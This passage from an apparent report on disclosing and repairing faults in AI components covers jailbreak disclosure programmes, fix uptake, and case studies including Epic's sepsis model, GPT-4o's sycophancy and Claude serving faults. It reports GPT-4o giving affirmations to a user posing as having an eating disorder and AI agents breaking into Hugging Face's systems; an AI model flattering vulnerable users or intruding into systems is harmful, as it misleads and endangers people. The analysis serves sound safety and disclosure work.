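A coordinator could reduce that risk. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) proposes an independent clearinghouse that would check reports, rate them on a common scale, notify every affected developer at once and agree on a publication date. CERT/CC, a US coordination centre, has done similar work for software vulnerabilities since 1988.

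Barton-Cooper reports sending SpaceXAI evidence of a serious jailbreak in October 2025 and getting only an automated reply. This is one researcher's experience, and both he and Gleave would probably benefit from better reporting routes, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave runs a nonprofit that tests models for developers. Google considers disclosure programmes the wrong way to handle jailbreaks because repairs need long-term work by people in several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if Google is right about the repairs, the people doing that work would still need the reports.

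### Early publication or delay

Adopters need to know about a fault to protect themselves, but a public description also helps attackers. McGregor and colleagues concluded from the OLMo exercise that it was still an open question what to disclose about AI flaws and when.

The case for delaying publication of a fault is strongest when an attacker can use it immediately and adopters can do nothing until a repair arrives. Publishing early makes sense when attackers already know about the fault or adopters can safely switch off the affected feature, and most of all when the fault does harm without an attacker. If training code gives some examples the wrong weight, for instance, secrecy protects nobody, and users may waste weeks training faulty models.

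Delay also removes pressure on the developer. A common compromise in computer security is an embargo, where the finder keeps quiet for a fixed period, often a few months, and then publishes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise OpenAI and Anthropic for bounty contracts with no such end date. Anthropic's contract, for example, requires the company's consent before researchers disclose even resolved jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would still keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential, but would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a deadline, and warn governments and other affected developers before then.

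Anthropic has adopted some of these ideas in a newer programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and can publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The programme does not pay for reports.

Publishing a fix for open source code can also reveal the fault, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. It is safer for maintainers to prepare the fix privately, give major adopters a short time to test it, and publish the new version and the warning together.

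### Getting the fix installed

Publishing a repaired version does not change existing copies. If other projects have copied the faulty code, someone has to fix each copy, as happened with the averaging fault in training software. Downloaded weights stay on an adopter's computer until someone replaces them. Adopters also pin software to exact versions to keep their results the same, which helps in reproducing a fault but also preserves it.

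There is some evidence that outdated dependencies are a common problem. Nguyen and colleagues found dependency problems in about 24% of the discussions they analysed, and the most common kind was an outdated package with a known vulnerability. But neither a sample of discussions nor a download count can show what share of running copies include a particular fix.

Publishing a fix can do harm if too few users install it. Suppose 10,000 copies of a classifier have a fault, and attackers exploit it in one of every 1,000 copies each month, or ten copies. The maintainer publishes a fix, and users install it on 60% of copies, leaving 4,000 with the fault. If the announcement makes an attack on each of these five times as likely, attackers will exploit 20 copies a month, twice as many as before, even though most copies are fixed.

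More generally, if u is fix uptake and publication multiplies the rate of attack on an unrepaired copy by m, the number of attacks changes by a factor of

(1 − u) × m

At 60% uptake, publication reduces attacks only if m is below 2.5. If the maintainer had first warned large adopters privately and raised uptake to 85%, there would be 7.5 attacks a month even with m at 5, fewer than the original ten. The calculation assumes attacks would otherwise have stayed at ten a month. If attackers were about to discover the fault anyway, there would be much less reason to delay publication.

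If 60% of copies have the fix but the other 40% handle 90% of all messages, the fix protects only 10% of messages. The maintainer should therefore ask each of the biggest adopters which version they run. It can also release the fix separately from new features, provide corrected copies of older versions, and mark faulty weights on the download page. Adopters of a retrained classifier will also want to know how many of their decisions might change, since they will not keep a version that blocks twice as many harmless messages.

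### Repairs that fit only the reports

A maintainer can fix every example in a report and leave most of the fault in place. Suppose the OLMo developers had retrained the model on the 20 prompts about invented laws until it handled them all correctly. If the model then failed 12 of a reviewer's 30 new prompts about other invented laws, its failure rate on such questions would still be about 40%. KataGo's defences likewise stopped known traps but lost to new variations.

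To check that a fix works beyond the reported examples, the maintainer can reserve some of them for testing. Someone who did not work on the fix should also write new examples, including harmless ones that look similar. In the OLMo case, the harmless examples would be questions about real laws, because a model that refuses every question containing the word "bill" would also pass the original 20 prompts. The maintainer should add the harmless examples and some of the failures to the permanent tests, and keep a few of them private, as with benchmarks.

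### Priorities set by the people who report most

The great majority of reports at the OLMo event concerned content filtering. This probably reflects the interests of people who attend a hacking conference more than the most common ways OLMo could harm its users. Twitter's bounty produced a much wider range of findings, partly because Twitter asked for reports of biases and other harms.

The number of reports can therefore be a poor guide to what to repair first. Suppose one fault affects 100 experienced programmers, 20% of whom report it, and another affects 10,000 speakers of a minority language, 0.1% of whom report it. The maintainer gets 20 reports about the first fault and 10 about the second, although the second affects 100 times as many people.

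Maintainers can correct for this by ranking faults according to estimates of how many people each one affects and how badly. The reports alone don't contain this information, so maintainers will need a small sample of real use or a few tests of their own. If a large group of users sends almost no reports, the maintainer can pay a few of its members to test the component and help them write up what they find.

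## Judging whether a release found more than closed testing would have

Judging a release means comparing the faults people found afterwards with those they would have found if the component had stayed closed. If a maintainer pays ten speakers of a neglected language to test a published classifier and they find a serious fault, publication may not have been necessary to find it, because the developer could have given the same ten people private access.

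A developer that doesn't publish a component can wait for users of the closed product to complain, pay outsiders to test the component, or give its own staff more time to test it. Anyone judging a release should compare it with the best of these options at a similar cost. A year of public access will look good next to the few days that some independent specialists now get with a new model. Axios reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, wants outside testing to begin during training because he thinks a misaligned model could already do harm then. Closed testing at that stage might find some faults before a public release could.

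The date of discovery also matters. If outsiders find a fault in March that staff would have found in September, the release has prevented up to six months of harm but hasn't added to the number of faults that people eventually find.

### Why a list of successes cannot settle it

A list of faults reported by outsiders leaves out those that outsiders found but never reported, which makes the release look less useful than it was. It also doesn't show which faults the developer's staff had already found but never announced, which makes the release look more useful than it was. Two companies could each publish a list of 20 faults from outsiders, even though one company's staff had already found 15 of the faults on its list and the other's had found none.

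Closed systems, such as Twitter's cropper before Twitter opened it, show roughly what people find without access to the component. The closed systems below are also a biased sample, because they came to public attention only after somebody noticed a fault.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. According to Epic's documents, the model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, which means a randomly chosen patient with sepsis would score higher than a randomly chosen patient without it about four times in five.

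In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, which they described as the first independent validation. They report an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%). It caught only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics, the group such a tool is supposed to help.

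Epic replied that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning the tool needs before use, and that the hospital had chosen a fairly low threshold for alerts, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases. It would not have changed the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

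The two sides also defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

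Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* how much the timing of predictions matters. Using 77,582 stays at the same hospital, they got an AUC of 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also excluded predictions made after treatment began. The model used antibiotics as an input, so it was probably often detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis.

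Publishing the model might have exposed this sooner, but it's hard to say by how much. Epic said that its customers' administrators could already see the full formula and inputs. Publication would have let other researchers see them too, and one might have become suspicious on seeing antibiotics among the inputs. But the formula alone would not have shown how Epic dated the onset of sepsis, and nobody could have calculated an AUC without thousands of patient records. Hospitals had the records and the model, yet about three years passed before the Michigan study. Epic could probably have found the problem most easily by leaving out predictions made after treatment orders, since it had used such orders to date the onset.

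An outsider with records from one hospital could also have reached the wrong conclusion. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for outside validations. A later University of Michigan article, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

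In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that addressed earlier criticisms of its methods. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with or better than Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. Criticism of a closed component seems to have contributed to a better version. But in August 2025, about three years after the release, 95 organisations were using the new version and more than 100 still had the old one.

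### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI's offline evaluations and a small user trial missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o's April 2025 update, but users soon complained that the model praised and agreed with them too much. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about someone who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, which ChatGPT supplied. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions two days after completing the rollout and began restoring the previous version the next day.

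OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, in an explanation reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). A few days later, it added that several changes had each looked beneficial on their own but might have caused the sycophancy in combination.

Publishing the weights could hardly have exposed the fault much faster, but it would have let outsiders measure how often the model flattered people and study that version after OpenAI withdrew it. It would also have let people who liked the flattery keep using the model. With the training code, outsiders could have seen the new reward for thumbs-up clicks, but they would probably have had as much trouble as OpenAI's staff predicting how it would interact with the other changes.

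More internal testing would have been the better alternative here. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so testers had a standard to use. After the incident, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when user trials looked good. It also planned to let some users try certain models early and give direct feedback. This lets more people try a model without giving them copies that OpenAI can't recall.

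### Three faults in Claude's service

Anthropic took longer to find the faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. Outsiders would have needed different kinds of access to detect each one.

| Fault | Introduced | Corrected | What users could notice | Access that might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | From 4 September | Worse answers, often several in a row | A copy of the model for comparison |
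| A wrong setting corrupted the output | 25 August | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | None beyond ordinary use |
| A compiler fault disrupted the choice of words | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | Inconsistent quality | The serving code and the same type of chip |

The routing fault was on Anthropic's servers, so nobody running a private copy of Claude would have encountered it. But an outsider with a private copy could have sent the same questions to both versions and shown that the hosted one was doing worse. This would have taken many comparisons at first, when only 0.8% of requests were misrouted. If requests were independent, 100 of them would have had about a 55% chance of including at least one misrouted request. The fault later spread, and about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during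 the period had at least one message misrouted.

Few outsiders could have reproduced the compiler fault, because the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024 that happened to hide the fault, then removed it in August because it thought it had fixed the underlying cause. Someone who could read the code's history might have questioned the removal, but Anthropic's engineers had that history and still went ahead.

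Anthropic later developed more sensitive evaluations and planned to run them continuously on its live systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters, which it could easily have included from the start.

Victims of a closed system can also discover a fault before they know its source. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that AI agents had broken into the company's systems, but Hugging Face didn't know which model had driven them until OpenAI (2026) traced the attack to its own models five days later. Having the weights of OpenAI's models would probably not have let Hugging Face identify the source as quickly as OpenAI could from its internal records. Hugging Face did benefit from access to a different model, the open-weight GLM-5.2, which it used to analyse the attack after hosted models refused.

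### Estimating how many faults remain

These cases are little help in estimating how many faults nobody has found. If staff and outsiders search the same version separately, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate that number. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They mark some fish, release them and count how many marked ones appear in the next catch.

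Suppose staff find 40 faults and outsiders find 30, with 6 on both lists. Outsiders have found 6 of the 40 faults that staff know about, or 15%. If they are equally good at finding the rest, their 30 faults are also 15% of the total, which is therefore 30/0.15 = 200. In general,

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each group found, m is the number that both found, and N is the estimated total. The two groups have found 40 + 30 − 6 = 64 different faults, so about 136 remain unknown.

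The formula tends to give too high a total when the overlap is small. A common correction is

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

which gives 41 × 31/7 − 1 ≈ 181 faults in total, about 117 of them unknown. This is still very uncertain. The standard error is about 51, so a rough 95% interval runs from 80 to 280.

*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that the method needs only the number of faults each group found alone and the number both found. The maintainer must decide carefully whether two reports describe the same fault. If the maintainer fails to match the reports for two of the six shared faults, the overlap falls to four and the uncorrected estimate of the total rises from 200 to 300.

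### When the estimate goes wrong

The formula assumes that a fault on one group's list is as likely as any other fault to be on the other group's list. The table shows what happens on average when this is false.

| Situation | True total | Staff find | Outsiders find | Both find | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assumption holds | 200 | 40 | 30 | 6 | 200 |
| Some faults are easier for everyone | 240 | 40 | 30 | 11 | 109 |
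| The groups look in different places | 100 | 40 | 30 | 8 | 150 |

In the second row, 40 faults are easy to find, and each group finds half of them. The other 200 are hard, and staff find 10% of them while outsiders find 5%. Both groups are more likely to find the easy faults, so their lists overlap a lot and the estimate is less than half the true total.

In the third row, half the faults are in the code and half concern languages. Staff find 60% of the code faults and 20% of the language faults, while outsiders find 10% and 50%. The overlap is smaller than it would be if each group were equally good at finding both kinds of fault, so the estimate is too high. Both errors can occur at once, and it's impossible to tell from the three counts alone which is larger. The estimate also leaves out faults that neither group could recognise.

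Normal release practice can make the overlap meaningless. Developers usually repair the faults they find before release, so outsiders can't find them again. If the developer publishes a list of the remaining known faults, outsiders have little reason to report those either. With no overlap, the corrected formula gives an estimate of 1,270 faults for the same counts of 40 and 30, which mainly reflects a lack of information.

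A developer that wants a usable estimate of how much a release adds to closed testing can have staff and outsiders test the same version during the same month, and keep the staff's list of faults secret until the end. It should still repair dangerous faults immediately and count them separately.

The estimate is more reliable with more than two groups. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable results. Some versions of the method allow for some faults being easier to find than others. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies capture-recapture to software tested by many outsiders, treating each batch of their reports as a separate catch. In its worked example, six batches contained 12 different bugs, and the method predicted 24 in total.

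### The chance that the next report is new

The number of remaining faults is a poor guide to how many people they affect, since one fault that every user meets affects more people than ten in a rarely used setting. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) instead estimate the chance of meeting a new fault, by dividing the number of faults that appear in exactly one report by the total number of reports. If 500 reports describe 60 faults, and 20 of those faults appear only once, the estimated chance is 20/500, or 4%.

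They present this figure as a conservative upper bound on the chance that a user will meet a new fault. On average it overestimates that chance, but it can be too low in any particular case. In their simulation with 20 equally common faults and 25 reports, it was at least as high as the true value only 53% of the time.

The share of reports that involve a new fault can't be applied directly to all uses, because people who encounter no fault don't send reports. If 1% of uses go visibly wrong and 4% of those involve a new fault, about 0.04% of all uses involve a new visible fault. This calculation leaves out failures that nobody notices.

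Maintainers can use this method only if they count duplicate reports. Many bug trackers merge duplicates into one entry, and if every fault appears exactly once, the formula gives 100% however well people have tested the component.

### What to record from the first day

A developer can't easily reconstruct most of this information a year later, so it should start collecting it on release day.

| Measure | What to record | Mistake to avoid |
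|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad the harm is and how many people it affects, on a scale written before release | Counting a typing error and a dangerous miss as one fault each |
| Could an internal test have caught it? | The test, its likely cost and whether anyone had proposed it | Deciding with hindsight that every test was obvious |
| Access and payment | What the finder needed to see or run, and who paid for the work | Crediting the release with a fault that hosted access would have exposed |
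| Time to discovery | When the fault entered the component and when somebody first reported it | Forgetting the faults that nobody has found |
| Time to repair | Dates for every confirmed fault, including those still open | Averaging only the faults with a repair |
| Fix uptake | The share of copies, and of traffic, with each fix after 30, 90 and 365 days | Treating downloads as installations |
| Known misuse | Each confirmed case, and whether the attacker needed a copy of the component | Assuming that no reports means no misuse |
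| Effort | Hours and money that staff, paid testers and volunteers spent searching | Comparing three employees with 3,000 volunteers |

Repair times are particularly easy to misread. A maintainer who repaired 5 of 20 faults in ten days each and left the other 15 open for six months can truthfully report an average repair time of ten days. The share of faults repaired within six months, 25%, would be more useful. Discovery times have a similar problem, as with the training-code faults that went unnoticed for months or years.

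With these records, a developer can roughly estimate what the release added. Suppose outsiders report 30 faults, and staff already knew about 6. Reviewers might judge that users of a hosted version would have reported 10 of the remaining 24 and that paid testers would have found another 8. That leaves 6 faults to credit to the release. The developer should then consider how serious those 6 are, since one dangerous fault could justify the release even though six trivial ones probably wouldn't.

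Reviewers who already know what outsiders found will tend to overestimate how easily others could have found it. The developer can test the reviewers' judgement by giving paid testers the original version and a general brief, without telling them about the findings. A developer with many similar components could also publish a random half and spend the same amount testing the rest privately. With only two or three components, the result would depend too much on chance.

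### When to narrow or withdraw later releases

The developer should decide before release which results would change its plans, because almost any result can be made to look encouraging afterwards.

The strongest reason to restrict later versions is a confirmed attack that caused serious harm and depended on having a copy of the component. If fixes are slow or few adopters install them, the developer should offer the next version only as a hosted service or give the weights only to selected testers. It should also reconsider open release if publishing fixes keeps leading to more successful attacks on unpatched copies.

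A lack of useful reports is harder to interpret. If a developer had good reason to expect outsiders to report three serious faults a year that other methods would miss, the chance of getting none in a year by bad luck would be only about 5%. The first thing to check is whether outsiders tested the component. If hardly anyone ran it, the developer can try paying people to test it. If several capable groups searched thoroughly and found only what staff already knew, another release is unlikely to add much to the testing, though it may still be worthwhile for small organisations that need the component.

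If serious reports arrive faster than the maintainer can handle them, the developer should delay further releases until it has more staff. If many adopters use the component outside its tested scope despite clear warnings, the developer could publish a narrower version or offer only a hosted one that rejects unsupported uses. A large number of reports is not in itself a reason to withdraw the component, since finding faults was one of the aims of releasing it.

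The developer can often restrict one part of a release and keep publishing the rest. If a benchmark's answers have leaked, for example, the developer could keep the scoring code public and replace the questions with private ones.

Withdrawing a component that is already public has less effect, because existing copies stay in use. If the developer also stops issuing fixes, honest adopters may be worse off than before. The developer can stop new downloads but should leave the warnings online, notify the adopters it knows about, and keep repairing serious faults until adopters have had time to find a replacement.
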